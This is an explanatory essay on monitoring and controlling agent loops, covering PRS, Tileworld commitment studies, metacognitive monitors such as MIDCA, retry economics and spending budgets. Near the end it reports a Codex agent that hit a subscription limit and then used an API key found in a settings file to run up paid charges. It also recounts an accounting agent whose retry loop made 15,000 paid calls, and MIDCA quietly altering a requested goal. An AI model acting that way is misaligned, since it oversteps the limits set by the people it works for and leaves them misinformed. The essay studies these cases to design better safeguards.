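The shuttle procedure for a failed regulator uses a conditional suspension. The regulator reduces the pressure between the helium supply and a propellant tank. After the fault drives the pressure above 300 psi, PRS has the valves on the failed line closed and the backup regulator's valve opened. It should then hand control of that valve to the onboard computers, but they would shut it again while the pressure remained too high. PRS therefore suspends the task until the pressure falls below 300 psi and meanwhile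 works on other things. When the condition is met, the interpreter by default suspends whatever it is doing and resumes the waiting task at once, although a metalevel plan can override this.

PRS records what a suspended task is waiting for, so an operator can tell it apart from a stuck one, which is not always possible with an idle Soar agent. But the condition may never be met, so the shuttle plan that monitors valve switches has a time limit. An indicator normally takes about two seconds to show a valve's new position, so a brief mismatch with the switch is not a fault. The plan waits until the indicator and switch agree or ten seconds have passed, and alerts the astronaut or a mission controller if the indicator still shows the valve between positions.

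PRS also needs a way to abandon a goal that it cannot achieve. Georgeff and Ingrand point out that an agent rarely knows enough about the world to prove that a goal is impossible, so by default PRS tries every applicable KA instance once and drops the goal if none succeeds. A KA instance is a plan with particular values filled in, so closing valve 1 and closing valve 2 by the same procedure are different instances.

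Trying the same instance again might succeed, but the program usually lacks the knowledge of the world needed to predict whether it will. Georgeff and Ingrand compare their rule with the behavior of RAP, another system of the period, which kept reinvoking methods it had already tried and so risked looping indefinitely. In PRS, the failure of a goal is itself an event that can trigger a metalevel plan. This plan can retry an instance, for example because a blocked path has since cleared, or use deduction to look for a new approach. A programmer could also use it to notify a person once the program has exhausted its standard methods.

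The once-only rule stops one kind of loop, repeated attempts at a single goal by the same means. It doesn't stop a plan whose body contains an endless loop. Nor would it stop two plans that undo each other, such as one that opens a valve whenever the pressure is low and another that closes it whenever the pressure is high. Each opening and closing succeeds, so no goal ever fails, and each change in pressure is a new event that legitimately triggers the next plan. The Soar program that puts block A on block B and takes it off again has the same weakness.

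### How committed should an agent be?

PRS sticks to a chosen plan by default, but its programmers can make it more cautious by adding metalevel plans that trigger often. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulation for studying which setting works better. An agent moves around a grid on which holes appear and disappear, and in the original version it scores points by pushing tiles into them. Researchers can vary the agent's strategy and the behaviour of the world. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment.

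David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They measured effectiveness as the points an agent scored divided by the highest score it could have achieved. A cautious agent made a new plan after every step, a second agent after every four steps, and a bold agent only when it had completed its plan. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how much time the agent spent making each plan.

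All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. Long planning times hurt the cautious agent most, because it planned most often. In slowly changing worlds, the bold agent did well because its plans usually remained valid to the end. In fast-changing worlds where planning was quick, the cautious agent could do better, because the bold agent kept walking toward holes that had already disappeared.

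Kinny and Georgeff then let the bold agent replan when its target disappeared, and this version beat the more cautious agents. It avoided the main drawback of commitment without constantly replanning. An event that makes the plan pointless is a better reason to reconsider than the passing of a fixed number of steps. Soar's Goal Dependency Set works on a similar principle, discarding a substate only when a fact that the reasoning relied on has changed.

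The agents in this experiment had perfect knowledge of the grid and always made correct plans. They could therefore tell at once when a target disappeared, whereas the shuttle program had to work out whether a changed pressure reading came from a leak or a broken sensor. Because the agents' plans were always correct, the experiment could not show whether commitment makes an agent persist with a plan that was wrong from the start. It supports sticking with good plans in a changing world, but an agent that repeats a failing action has a different problem.

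In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Her agent also had to keep itself fueled and build stockpiles of tiles, and it earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, so it had more to deliberate about. It filtered out new options that conflicted with its current plans, unless an option looked important enough to trigger a predefined override. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time units for each combination.

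The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the benefit of commitment was greatest at intermediate rates. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest rate, where scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task, or at the fastest, where both agents failed at almost everything. Pollack explains that as a world speeds up, agents lose more by spending time reasoning, which favours commitment, but they also lose more by missing opportunities, which counts against it. She also found that beyond a certain point, making the agent more or less committed no longer affected its performance.

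### Deciding when to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff fixed the agent's degree of commitment in advance in their experiments, as did Pollack. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide during the run. In their version of the BDI control loop, the agent observes the world and updates its beliefs on every pass, then calls a function named reconsider. If the function returns true, the agent reviews its options, chooses its intentions and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. If it returns false, the agent skips these steps and performs the next action.

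Ideally, the function would return true only when deliberation would change the agent's intentions. Deliberating without changing them wastes time, and skipping a deliberation that would have changed them leaves the agent on the wrong task. The agent can't know the outcome before it deliberates, so Schut and Wooldridge have it estimate whether deliberating is worth more than acting, using Russell and Wefald's general rule for the value of a computation.

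In their Tileworld, the agent scores simply by reaching a hole, and it compares two distances. One is the distance d to the hole it is heading for. The other is the average distance a from the agent to a square on the grid, divided by h, the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps going if

d < a / h

and otherwise reconsiders. Suppose the average distance is 12 squares and the agent expects three new holes to have appeared. The threshold is then 4, so an agent 3 squares from its target carries on, and one that is 6 squares away stops to look for a closer hole. The agent does not see the new holes before it deliberates. It knows only how often they tend to appear.

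Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one that never replanned before finishing a plan and a cautious one that replanned before every action. Each ran on a 20-by-20 grid for 15,000 time steps, in 25 trials per setting. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change, and the bold agent did better than the cautious one only when the world changed slowly. When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent was much less effective than the other two, and the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

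Schut and Wooldridge's finding that cautious agents do better in fast-changing worlds when planning takes no time seems to conflict with Pollack's finding that the committed agent never did worse. Differences in design could explain this. Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent could not notice any change until its plan ended, while even Pollack's most committed agent had an override for important options. Reasoning also took time in Pollack's experiment, so a cautious agent had less time to act.

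The adaptive agent became less committed when planning took longer, which is surprising because slow planning seems like a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so it has to replan sooner. Another reason may be that the Tileworld rule, which compares d with a/h, leaves out planning time, whereas their general theory subtracts the time that deliberation takes. The experiment also made estimation easy, since the researchers gave the agent the true rate at which holes appear, and that rate never changed during a run. An agent working on someone's computer would have to estimate how often the files, the instructions or the goal are likely to change.

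In this loop, an agent can update its beliefs without changing what it does. If a person sends a correction while reconsider returns false, the agent records the message and then performs the next action of the old plan. Such a message would never affect the Tileworld rule, which depends only on distances and the expected number of new holes. A designer who wants corrections to take effect immediately has to handle them outside the agent's estimate of whether thinking is worthwhile. The designer could use Pollack's override or a PRS metalevel plan that always puts a person's messages first.

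## Metacognitive loop and MIDCA: a second cycle that monitors the first

PRS runs its metalevel plans in the same cycle as the plans they control. Other designers gave the monitor its own cycle. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, sketched the idea in *B-BRAINS*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He divides a mind into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which can observe and influence only the A-brain.

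Minsky lists several things the B-brain might learn to recognise, beginning with a loop. If A appears to be repeating itself, B makes it stop and do something else. If A is lost in detail, B makes it take a higher-level view. B doesn't need to know what A is working on, and Minsky compares it to a management consultant who can assess a client's strategy without knowing the client's profession.

That lack of information also causes false alarms. When A adds up a long column of numbers, B detects the same operation repeatedly and may interrupt a task that is going well. To tell this apart from a real loop, a monitor needs information about what should change as the work proceeds. Here, the count of numbers left to add should fall after each addition.

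### Expectations and their violation

Michael Anderson, Donald Perlis and their colleagues at the University of Maryland built monitors that check expectations of this kind. They call the method the metacognitive loop, where metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. One case that motivated their work was a robot vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for driverless vehicles. The vehicle ran into a fence that its sensors could not detect, so it kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save its motors. Checking whether the vehicle made progress when it tried to drive forward could have revealed the problem without any knowledge of fences.

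In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis illustrate the loop with a missed lunch. Person B is waiting at a restaurant and expects to see person A at noon.

1. Record: the program stores the expectation and the time at which it falls due.
2. Note: at noon, a rule turns the expectation into a belief that A is there, while perception reports that A is not. Another rule looks for any statement stored alongside its own negation, and it records the contradiction as an anomaly.
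3. Assess: the program compares the anomaly with a list of known types, each of which has its own list of responses. This one is a missed appointment, and the first response listed is to phone A.
4. Guide: the program carries out the response and keeps checking whether it works.

If the anomaly matches no known type, the program falls back on a general response. It can ask for help, proceed by trial and error, put the task on hold, give up or ignore the problem. An agent can therefore respond sensibly to a fault it does not understand. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) argues that many systems would improve significantly if they could just move into a safe state and call for help.

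A program that treats contradictions as signs of error needs an unusual logic. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a program that held contradictory beliefs and drew all their consequences would believe everything. Anderson and Perlis use active logic, in which each inference takes one time step and only conclusions the program has already drawn count as beliefs. The program can detect a contradiction one step after it appears and stop using either statement until it has settled which is right.

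The method also helps when a person corrects the agent. In one test, a user told a program to send "the Boston train" to New York. Several trains were in Boston, and when the program sent the wrong one, the user said no and repeated the request. An older dialogue system, TRAINS-96, sent the same train again. The version with a metacognitive loop treated the clash between the two commands as a sign that it had misunderstood "the Boston train". It chose a different train, or asked for the train's name if no other was in Boston.

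Expectations can also cover the operation of the whole system. Anderson and colleagues describe a satellite that received a command to turn away from Earth and look at a star, but no command to turn back. Its antenna pointed away from Earth, so mission control could not correct the mistake, and the satellite was lost. A general expectation of frequent contact with Earth might have led it to turn back. This expectation is important for oversight because an agent that has lost contact with its operator can't receive an order to stop.

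### An experiment with changing rewards

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on a program that learns by trial and error. It moves around an eight-by-eight grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. The program uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for every action in every square. After taking action a in square s, receiving reward r and arriving in square s′, it updates the table:

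Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in the new square. The learning rate α, here 0.5, sets how far each experience shifts the old value, and the discount γ, here 0.9, makes distant rewards count for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest value, but it moves at random 5% of the time to keep exploring.

The researchers let the program take 10,000 actions, enough to learn a good policy, and then changed the rewards without warning. In one case, the corners swapped their values of 10 and −10. They tried 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each, and measured the average reward per action as a share of the best achievable average. They compared the standard learner with five versions that monitored their own performance.

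| Version | What triggers a response | Response | Score after the change | Score in the last 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Three unexpected rewards in a row | Discard the table and start over | 0.545 | Not reported |
| Sensitive | Three anomalies, which can also be long gaps between rewards or a drop in the average | Discard the table and start over | 0.546 | 0.64 |
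| Steady exploration | As for "sensitive" | Move at random 80% of the time for 2,000 actions | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | As for "sensitive" | The same, but falling gradually from 80% to 5% | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | Three anomalies, scored by severity | Start over if severe, otherwise explore more for a while | 0.567 | Not reported |

Starting over helped after large changes, when most of the old table was wrong, but hurt after small ones. When the rewards changed from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, the simple version discarded a policy that was still good and did worse than the standard learner while it relearned. The sensitive version reacted faster to large changes but overreacted to minor fluctuations, and in some runs it went through three or four policies.

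The sophisticated version matched its response to the problem. A long gap between rewards or a drop in performance scored 2 points, and a penalty that had turned into a reward scored 4. If three anomalies added up to more than 7, the program started over. Otherwise it raised its rate of random moves by a tenth of the total. For example, three long gaps gave 6 points and raised the rate by 0.6. Anderson and Perlis explain that the program first treats a long gap as a sign that it is cycling between squares. Random moves can break such a cycle, but if they fail, the program relearns everything.

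This version scored about 7% higher than the standard learner on average, with larger gains after big changes. The researchers designed it after seeing how the other versions failed on the same 22 changes, so part of its lead may come from tuning to this test. The ranking also depends on which actions are counted. Steady exploration had the lowest score overall but the highest in the last 2,000 actions, because exploring lowered the agent's score early and raised it later.

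Anderson and colleagues also give a condition for when monitoring pays off. Let D be the number of real problems the monitor detects, V the average value of responding to one, F the number of false alarms and I their average cost. Ignoring the cost of running the monitor, it improves performance if

D·V > F·I.

If a correct response gains 100 points and a false alarm loses 20, the monitor is worth having as long as it raises fewer than five false alarms for each real problem. A false alarm does less harm when the agent responds by asking a person a question than when it discards everything it has learned, so a monitor that only asks questions can be more sensitive.

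### MIDCA's two cycles

The metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture (MIDCA) extends this approach to an agent that plans. Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, describe the first version with a complete metacognitive cycle. At the object level, the agent goes through six phases:

1. Perceive: it identifies the objects around it and how they relate to each other.
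2. Interpret: it compares what it observes with what it expected, tries to explain any discrepancy and may create a new goal.
3. Evaluate: it checks whether it has achieved its current goals.
4. Intend: it commits to new goals if it has none.
5. Plan: it works out a sequence of actions.
6. Act: it takes the next action in the plan.

The meta level has a similar cycle, but it takes a trace of the object level as input and its actions change the object level. Soar, by contrast, uses the same decision cycle in every substate. MIDCA's trace alternates between mental states and mental actions. Each state lists the current goal, all pending goals, the plan, the world model, any discrepancies and explanations, and the last action taken. MIDCA runs a full metacognitive cycle after each object-level phase, so the monitor can inspect a plan before the agent acts on it.

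An expectation at the meta level specifies a phase, the state before it and the state after it. For the Plan phase, the agent should have a goal beforehand and a plan afterward. If the planner returns nothing, the trace violates this expectation, and MIDCA detects an impasse without any task-specific knowledge. The meta level then looks for an explanation and sets a goal to remove the cause. It can switch to another planning method, change the agent's goal or have the agent learn something new.

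In a MIDCA demonstration set in a version of the blocks world, the agent had to build a tower with mortar in all three joints but had enough mortar for only one, so the planner failed. The meta level then changed the goal, replacing two of the mortared joints with plain stacking, and the planner found a plan. This was better than giving up, but the tower was weaker than the one requested. Once the goal has changed, the rest of the run looks like a success, so the person who asked for the tower may not learn about the change unless the program reports it.

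Cox and colleagues also describe a way to involve other agents before planning fails. If an agent has had to suspend a goal, for example because it lacks resources, the meta level can look for another agent to take over the goal. The first agent then has to make the request, explain why it needs help and negotiate.

### The gardening experiment

Cox and colleagues tested MIDCA in a simulated garden on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent has to remove invasive plants with herbicide and preserve the native ones. Its model of spraying omits the fact that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares.

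Suppose the agent sprays an invasive plant and a native plant next to it dies. The Interpret phase detects the dead plant but cannot explain it. That failure violates the meta-level expectation that trying to explain a discrepancy should produce an explanation. If another gardener had been spraying nearby, the agent would have had an ordinary explanation and the meta level would not have intervened.

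The meta level searches a library of explanation patterns and finds one that fits: the agent has just sprayed and nobody else is nearby, so its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete. The agent then sets a goal to learn a better model of spraying and runs a learning program on examples from failed plans. If the dead plant stood directly north of the target, the program learns that spraying a square also affects the square to its north, and the planner accounts for this from then on.

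In two experiments, the researchers compared this agent with a standard planner that did not learn. Each experiment had 2,000 trials, with 100 random gardens for each number of goals from 1 to 20. The learning agent achieved a larger share of its goals in both. Its lead was smaller when native plants made up 60% of the garden than when they made up 75%, which Cox and colleagues attributed to native plants growing next to invasive ones less often. Even with a perfect model, the agent could not achieve every goal, because some invasive plants grew where it could not spray them without killing a native one.

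The comparison does not show how much the metacognitive cycle contributed, since the standard agent lacked learning as well as monitoring. An agent that simply updated its model after every surprise might have done equally well. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that learning with and without metacognition is difficult to compare, because they regard deliberate learning as metacognitive.

The agent also had to do damage before it could learn, because the meta level had nothing to explain until a native plant died. If each rule covers only one direction, more plants had to die before the model was complete. This is acceptable in a simulated garden but not for an agent that deletes files.

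### What expectations miss

A monitor of this kind detects only violations of its expectations. The Soar program that puts block A on B and takes it off again would pass a check on each action, because every move has the effect it should. An expectation about the whole task, such as finishing the tower within 20 moves, would expose the loop. Anderson and Perlis similarly found that, in their grid, the time between rewards was a very useful indicator but the average reward per action was not. Muñoz-Avila and Dannenhauer (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, compare ways of defining expectations from different sources of knowledge and point out gaps in researchers' understanding of them.

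Expectations learned from experience can also be wrong. The grid learner had 10,000 actions to learn what normal performance looked like before anything changed. An agent that is stuck from the start has no such baseline and may come to treat being stuck as normal. The learner also had trouble with changes in places it avoided. It rarely visited a corner that had always carried a penalty, so it could take a long time to discover that the penalty had become a reward.

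Anderson and colleagues accept that a monitor will miss some changes, but argue that watching the agent's performance is still more practical than watching the world. The world is too large to model, whereas the agent is small and its designers know which measures matter. In their view, a change that doesn't affect performance isn't worth detecting. This is reasonable if the performance measure includes everything people care about. In the garden, a dead native plant counted as a failure because preserving native plants was one of the agent's goals. If the designers had listed only the removal of invasive plants, the monitor might have counted the same run as a success.

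### Who monitors the monitor

A monitor is a program too, so it can make mistakes or get stuck. Minsky suggests that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on, but this always leaves the last monitor unwatched. He also warns that if the A-brain and B-brain watch each other too closely, the system might become unstable.

The sensitive grid learner had a mild form of this instability, since it kept discarding policies that needed more time. Anderson and colleagues dealt with this by making the sophisticated version wait 2,000 actions after responding to a problem before it could respond again. This gave the remedy time to work, but if the world had changed again during the wait, the monitor would not have responded until the wait ended.

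Anderson and Perlis want their monitor to be simple and fast so that it does not get bogged down in its own work. Almost everything else in their proposed design can learn, but the monitor does not. The agent's learning therefore cannot weaken the monitor, though the monitor can't correct its own faults.

They also address the case where the monitor gets bogged down anyway, for instance because each attempt to carry out a response produces another anomaly. Every inference in active logic advances the clock, so the program can tell how long it has spent. If enough time passes without progress on a goal, that counts as an anomaly too, even if the monitor's own work took up the time, and the program has to abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help.

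This handles many cases, but the program can also reset its time limit based on the goal's importance. A monitor that keeps overrating a goal could therefore keep extending its own deadline. It also can't report a crash that stops its own clock. A fixed budget enforced by a separate process handles both problems, and a process that only counts and stops the run is much easier to verify than another monitor that reasons.

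More monitoring also takes time away from the task. Cox and colleagues concede that an agent under severe time pressure may do better to focus on solving the problem or acting. Their meta level handles only one goal at a time and makes very short plans, so the experiments do not show how it would perform with several faults at once.

### Logging and authority

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews older mechanisms alongside those in LLM agents and describes MIDCA as giving monitoring "causal authority over planning and execution". The review uses a five-level scale to rate how fully a modern system implements a mechanism. The second-highest level requires a trigger that carries out the control action automatically. The highest level also requires that experience change how the system controls itself in future, so storing a log without changing the system's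 policy is not enough. On this scale, a loop detector that halts a run ranks above one that only writes a warning to a file.

In the grid experiment, a learner that logged its anomalies but did nothing about them would have scored the same 0.530 as the standard version. A log can still help someone who reads it in time or has to work out afterward what went wrong. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, identified 36 architectures that keep records of their own reasoning. Designers have used such records to diagnose errors, set learning goals and escape repeated operations, among other things, but Nolte and colleagues found no shared benchmarks for comparing the results.

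A monitor that can change the agent's goal could change it to something the user did not want. To reduce this risk, a designer could let the monitor pause the agent or switch to another planner on its own, but require a person's approval to change the goal. In MIDCA's tower example, the program could ask for that approval as soon as the planner failed, before the agent had placed any blocks.

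## A runaway accounting agent: budgets and the value of another attempt

When a planner fails in MIDCA, a second cycle looks for the cause. An accounting agent at a global financial-services company instead kept retrying after a tool failed. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The agent was reconciling anomalies in the company's ledger when it called a formatting tool to handle a record with a corrupted null value, a damaged marker for missing data. The tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, costing about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

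The calls averaged about $3.33 each, at more than four calls a second. The agent reached an impasse because it had no method for repairing the record, and the impasse turned into a loop. If the attempts differed slightly, a check for identical calls would have missed them, but a count of calls or dollars would have included them all.

Churchill recommends a hard ceiling that software checks before each paid call, and a rule that an agent stops and hands over the record when it meets an error it can't resolve. He also argues that the agent should not have had direct write access to the billing databases, since it could have proposed corrections for someone else to apply. This matches Mandiant's own advice, which Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, summarises as a need for technical controls on the systems that AI can access. Feeding a program damaged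 records is an ordinary software test that might well have exposed the fault, so Churchill is less convincing when he writes that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught it, because no attacker was involved.

Churchill imagines a rate limit that stops the agent at call 200, by which point it would have spent about $670 on one bad record. Setting a less arbitrary ceiling requires an estimate of what another attempt is worth.

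### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the general theory in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a piece of thinking as an action, with a cost and a possible benefit, and the agent chooses it on the same grounds as any other action. This approach is called rational metareasoning. Let α be the action the agent would take now, α′ the action it would take after a further computation c, and C(c) the cost of that computation. The net value of c is

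V(c) = E[U(α′) − U(α)] − C(c),

where U measures how good an action turns out to be and E is the average over the possible results of the computation. The agent should continue as long as some computation has a positive net value, and otherwise act.

Suppose the agent can enter one of two corrections in the ledger. Correction A is worth $60 and correction B is worth $50 on average. For $3, the agent can look up the original invoice, which has a one in five chance of showing B to be worth $90 and will otherwise show B to be worth only $40. The lookup raises the expected value of the agent's choice from $60 to 0.2 × $90 + 0.8 × $60 = $66, a net gain of $3. If the invoice could never show B to be worth more than $60, the agent would enter A either way, and the $3 would be wasted.

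The formula is hard to apply exactly. Some computations are worth doing only because they make a later one useful, so the value of a step depends on the best choice of later steps and on all their possible results. Working that out is usually harder than the original task. It also takes time, so the agent would first have to decide whether to do it, and that decision requires computation too, which leads to an infinite regress.

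Russell and Wefald avoid the regress by approximating. Their agent considers only single steps, and it values each one as if it had to act immediately afterward. This estimate takes so little computation that the agent can make it every time without first deciding whether to. But the agent may ignore steps that are useful only in combination. For example, an encrypted log and its key are useless without each other, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would fetch neither.

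Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein's *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001) puts the hard calculation before the run. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far, like a route planner that keeps finding shorter routes. The designer collects statistics from earlier runs on how fast the answers improve. A program then works backward from the latest possible stopping time to produce a table. For each combination of answer quality and elapsed time, the table specifies whether to stop and, if not, how long to continue before checking again. Because checking also uses computing time, the table spaces out the checks. During the run, the monitor only looks up the right entry.

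This method depends on records of similar runs, which an operator of LLM agents may have for routine work. Some agents review their own work in a reflection phase before going on. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, advises developers to use past experience to identify categories of task that never benefit from this phase, and to disable it for them. It also suggests having a separate model judge the agent's decisions, because the agent's reported confidence is a less objective signal. No such records exist for a corrupted null that nobody has seen before, so the agent has to start by guessing its chances of success.

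### When to give up on a repair

Suppose repairing the ledger record is worth $100 and an attempt costs $3.33, the average price of a call in the incident. Each attempt succeeds independently with the same unknown probability θ. The agent starts with a uniform prior, considering every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

For a given θ, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of θ, this is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n failures followed by a success is θ(1 − θ)ⁿ, which averages to 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next attempt will succeed after n failures:

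p = 1/(n + 2).

The agent therefore begins with a chance of one half, which falls to a third after one failure and a tenth after eight. Another attempt is worth its price while

$100/(n + 2) > $3.33.

After 28 failures, the expected gain is a fraction of a cent more than the cost, so the agent tries once more. After 29 failures, the expected gain is $3.23, which is less than the cost, so the agent stops, having spent $96.57. At the accounting agent's speed, the 29 attempts would have taken about seven seconds.

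Here, considering only the next attempt works as well as planning further ahead. The chance of success falls with each failure and the price of an attempt stays the same, so if the next attempt is not worth making, no later one will be. Hansen and Zilberstein's theory includes cases like this, where looking one step ahead is enough.

The agent rarely needs all 29 attempts to repair a record. Under the uniform prior, it succeeds within 29 attempts in 29 cases out of 30, and it makes about four attempts on average, at a cost of $13. The rule also limits losses, because with this prior the agent always gives up just before its spending reaches the value of the repair.

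That limit is sensible only if the task's value is estimated well. If the repair had been worth $50,000, the same rule would have allowed about 15,000 attempts, roughly as many as the accounting agent made, so an agent that greatly overestimated the value of its task could follow the rule and still run up the same bill.

### What the answer depends on

The result of 29 is sensitive to its assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the $100 repair and the $3.33 attempts fixed.

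| Assumption | Failures before stopping |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior, as above | 29 |
| There is an even chance that the repair is impossible, and otherwise the prior is uniform | 4 |
| Each attempt also disrupts transactions worth $10 | 6 |
| A clerk can certainly make the repair for $15 | 3 |
| The same attempt always has the same result | 1 |

The uniform prior gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success and no weight to the repair being impossible. If the agent instead starts with a 50% chance that the repair is impossible, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures falls to 1/(n + 2)², because each failure also makes impossibility more likely. The agent then stops after four failures. This prior seems more realistic for a corrupted record, since the missing figure may not exist anywhere the agent can look.

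The clerk changes the result because giving up now has some value. The agent can hand over the record and still get the repair for $15, so succeeding by itself saves only $15. After three failures, the chance of success is one in five and the expected saving is $3, less than the price of a call. An agent that can pass work to a person should therefore give up much sooner than one working alone, provided someone is available to take the work.

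The last row describes a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. If it fails once, retrying with the same input will fail again, so PRS's default of trying each method once is the right policy. A language model's attempts usually vary a little, but if they are all based on the same mistake about the record, they will all fail, and treating them as independent overstates the chance of success.

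The one-step rule can also stop an agent too early. Suppose a repair is worth $100 and the record uses one of 40 equally likely formats, which the agent tests one by one at $3.33 each. The first attempt has a 1 in 40 chance of success, so its expected gain is only $2.50 and the rule rejects it. But each failure rules out a format, which raises the chance that the next attempt will work. Finding the right format takes 20.5 attempts on average and costs about $68, well below the value of the repair. When an agent learns from its failures in this way, the rule needs to look more than one attempt ahead.

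The calculation also assumes that the agent can recognise success. If it accepts a wrong correction, it stops with a damaged ledger, and if it cannot tell that a correction worked, it keeps trying until the rule ends the run.

### Fixed budgets

A developer can set a fixed budget without estimating the chance of success. In the example, a ceiling of $100 allows 30 calls, one more than the rule with the uniform prior. A ceiling equal to the value of the task is therefore reasonable when the developer knows little about the chance of success. It is too high when the repair is probably impossible, because it allows 30 calls when four would be enough.

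A developer can limit other things besides money. The table applies each kind of limit to the accounting agent, assuming an average price per call and a steady rate of calls.

| Limit on | Effect on the accounting agent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 90 steps with one call each cost about $300 | One step can start a script that makes thousands of calls |
| Time | One minute allows about 250 calls, or $830 | The clock also runs while the agent waits for a person |
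| Tokens | Limits what the model reads and writes | Charges from other paid services don't count |
| Money | $100 allows 30 calls | The software must know the price before the call |
| Delegation depth | None, if the agent delegates nothing | Any number of agents can work at the same level |

The limits that come with agent software vary widely. Anthropic's kit has no default limit on turns or cost, while Hermes allows 90 iterations but does not count those that execute code. In OpenAI's sample settings for Codex, the harness keeps at most 12,000 tokens of each tool's output, and by default it waits up to five minutes when it polls a background terminal. Like Soar's limit on rounds of rule firing within a phase, both Codex limits apply to single operations, so an agent could make 15,000 calls without exceeding either.

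A spending limit should block the call that would exceed it, which is difficult when many agents draw on one budget. Microsoft describes a control system that keeps a separate account for each run. By default, the software checks a local copy of the spending before each call and adds the actual cost to the shared account just afterward. This is fast, but the local copy can be out of date. If ten agents each see that $5 remains and each makes a $3.33 call, the run overspends by about $28. The software could prevent this by reserving each call's maximum price in the shared account beforehand, but then every call has to wait for the account. For cheap calls, it is simpler to set the limit a little below the amount the owner can afford to lose.

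Microsoft's system first tries to keep a run going by changing the next call, for example by using a cheaper model, shortening the prompt or fixing a loop. If that isn't enough, it halts the run and refuses every later call until an operator resumes it. Microsoft treats halting as a last resort because stopping a legitimate run can cause the outage the operator wanted to avoid. For the accounting agent, though, a cheaper model would probably have made the same futile attempts at a lower price. Halting provides stronger oversight because a person has to decide whether the run continues, but it does not repair transactions the agent has already disrupted.

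### Alerts and accounts that refill

Many organizations rely on alerts sent when spending passes a threshold. On Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), the activity log records a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. An alert based on cost would have reached the accounting agent's owners long after the loop ended. An alert based on the activity log would have arrived much sooner, but even a five-minute delay would have allowed about 1,250 calls, costing more than $4,000. Someone would then have to read the alert and know how to stop the agent.

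Attaching an automatic block to the alert does not remove the delay. InfoQ reports that Amazon's budget actions wait for the next refresh of the budget data, so a thief using a stolen key could run up charges for hours before the block took effect. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a similar case, in which an attacker found a consultant's exposed key and made more than 60,000 requests overnight. The account had a budget of about $7 and a spending cap of $1,400, but neither kept the bill below $18,000. The same settings would have been just as ineffective against a runaway agent.

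A prepaid account is safer only if automatic recharging is off, because the service should then refuse further calls when the balance reaches zero. If a card adds $50 whenever the balance runs low, the effective limit is whatever the bank will approve.

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes splitting a large job of analysing images and videos among ten Codex sessions. One session reached the usage limit of the user's subscription. Instead of stopping, the agent wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-as-you-go service directly, using a key it found in a settings file in its working directory. On one day in July, the scripts made 1,917 requests, which cost roughly $453 and triggered three automatic recharges. The month's bill came to $812.47, although the user had set a $600 spending limit for the organization.

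The subscription limit capped one account, but the agent had access to another. The model may have treated the limit as an ordinary obstacle to finishing the job. A budget is more reliable if the agent has no other means of paying, so developers should keep keys for paid services out of the directories where agents work.

A fixed-price plan without a second account does limit the loss to the plan's allowance. In *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, another user reports that an agent asked for a minor authorization when nobody was there to give it. The agent kept sending four or five messages a minute from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m., well over a thousand in all, and used up the allowance of a $200 plan, which was meant for all of the user's work. A separate limit for each run would have preserved the rest of the allowance. The harness could also have suspended the run until the authorization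 arrived, as PRS does with a task that is waiting for the pressure to fall, so that waiting used none of the allowance.

### One budget for every subagent

Many coding agents can also multiply their token use by starting subagents that each work on part of the task. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites a public bug report about Codex in which the logs showed 632 session loops running within one second. The user's agents created 248 sessions over two days and used up a weekly token allowance 20 to 50 times as fast as a single agent would.

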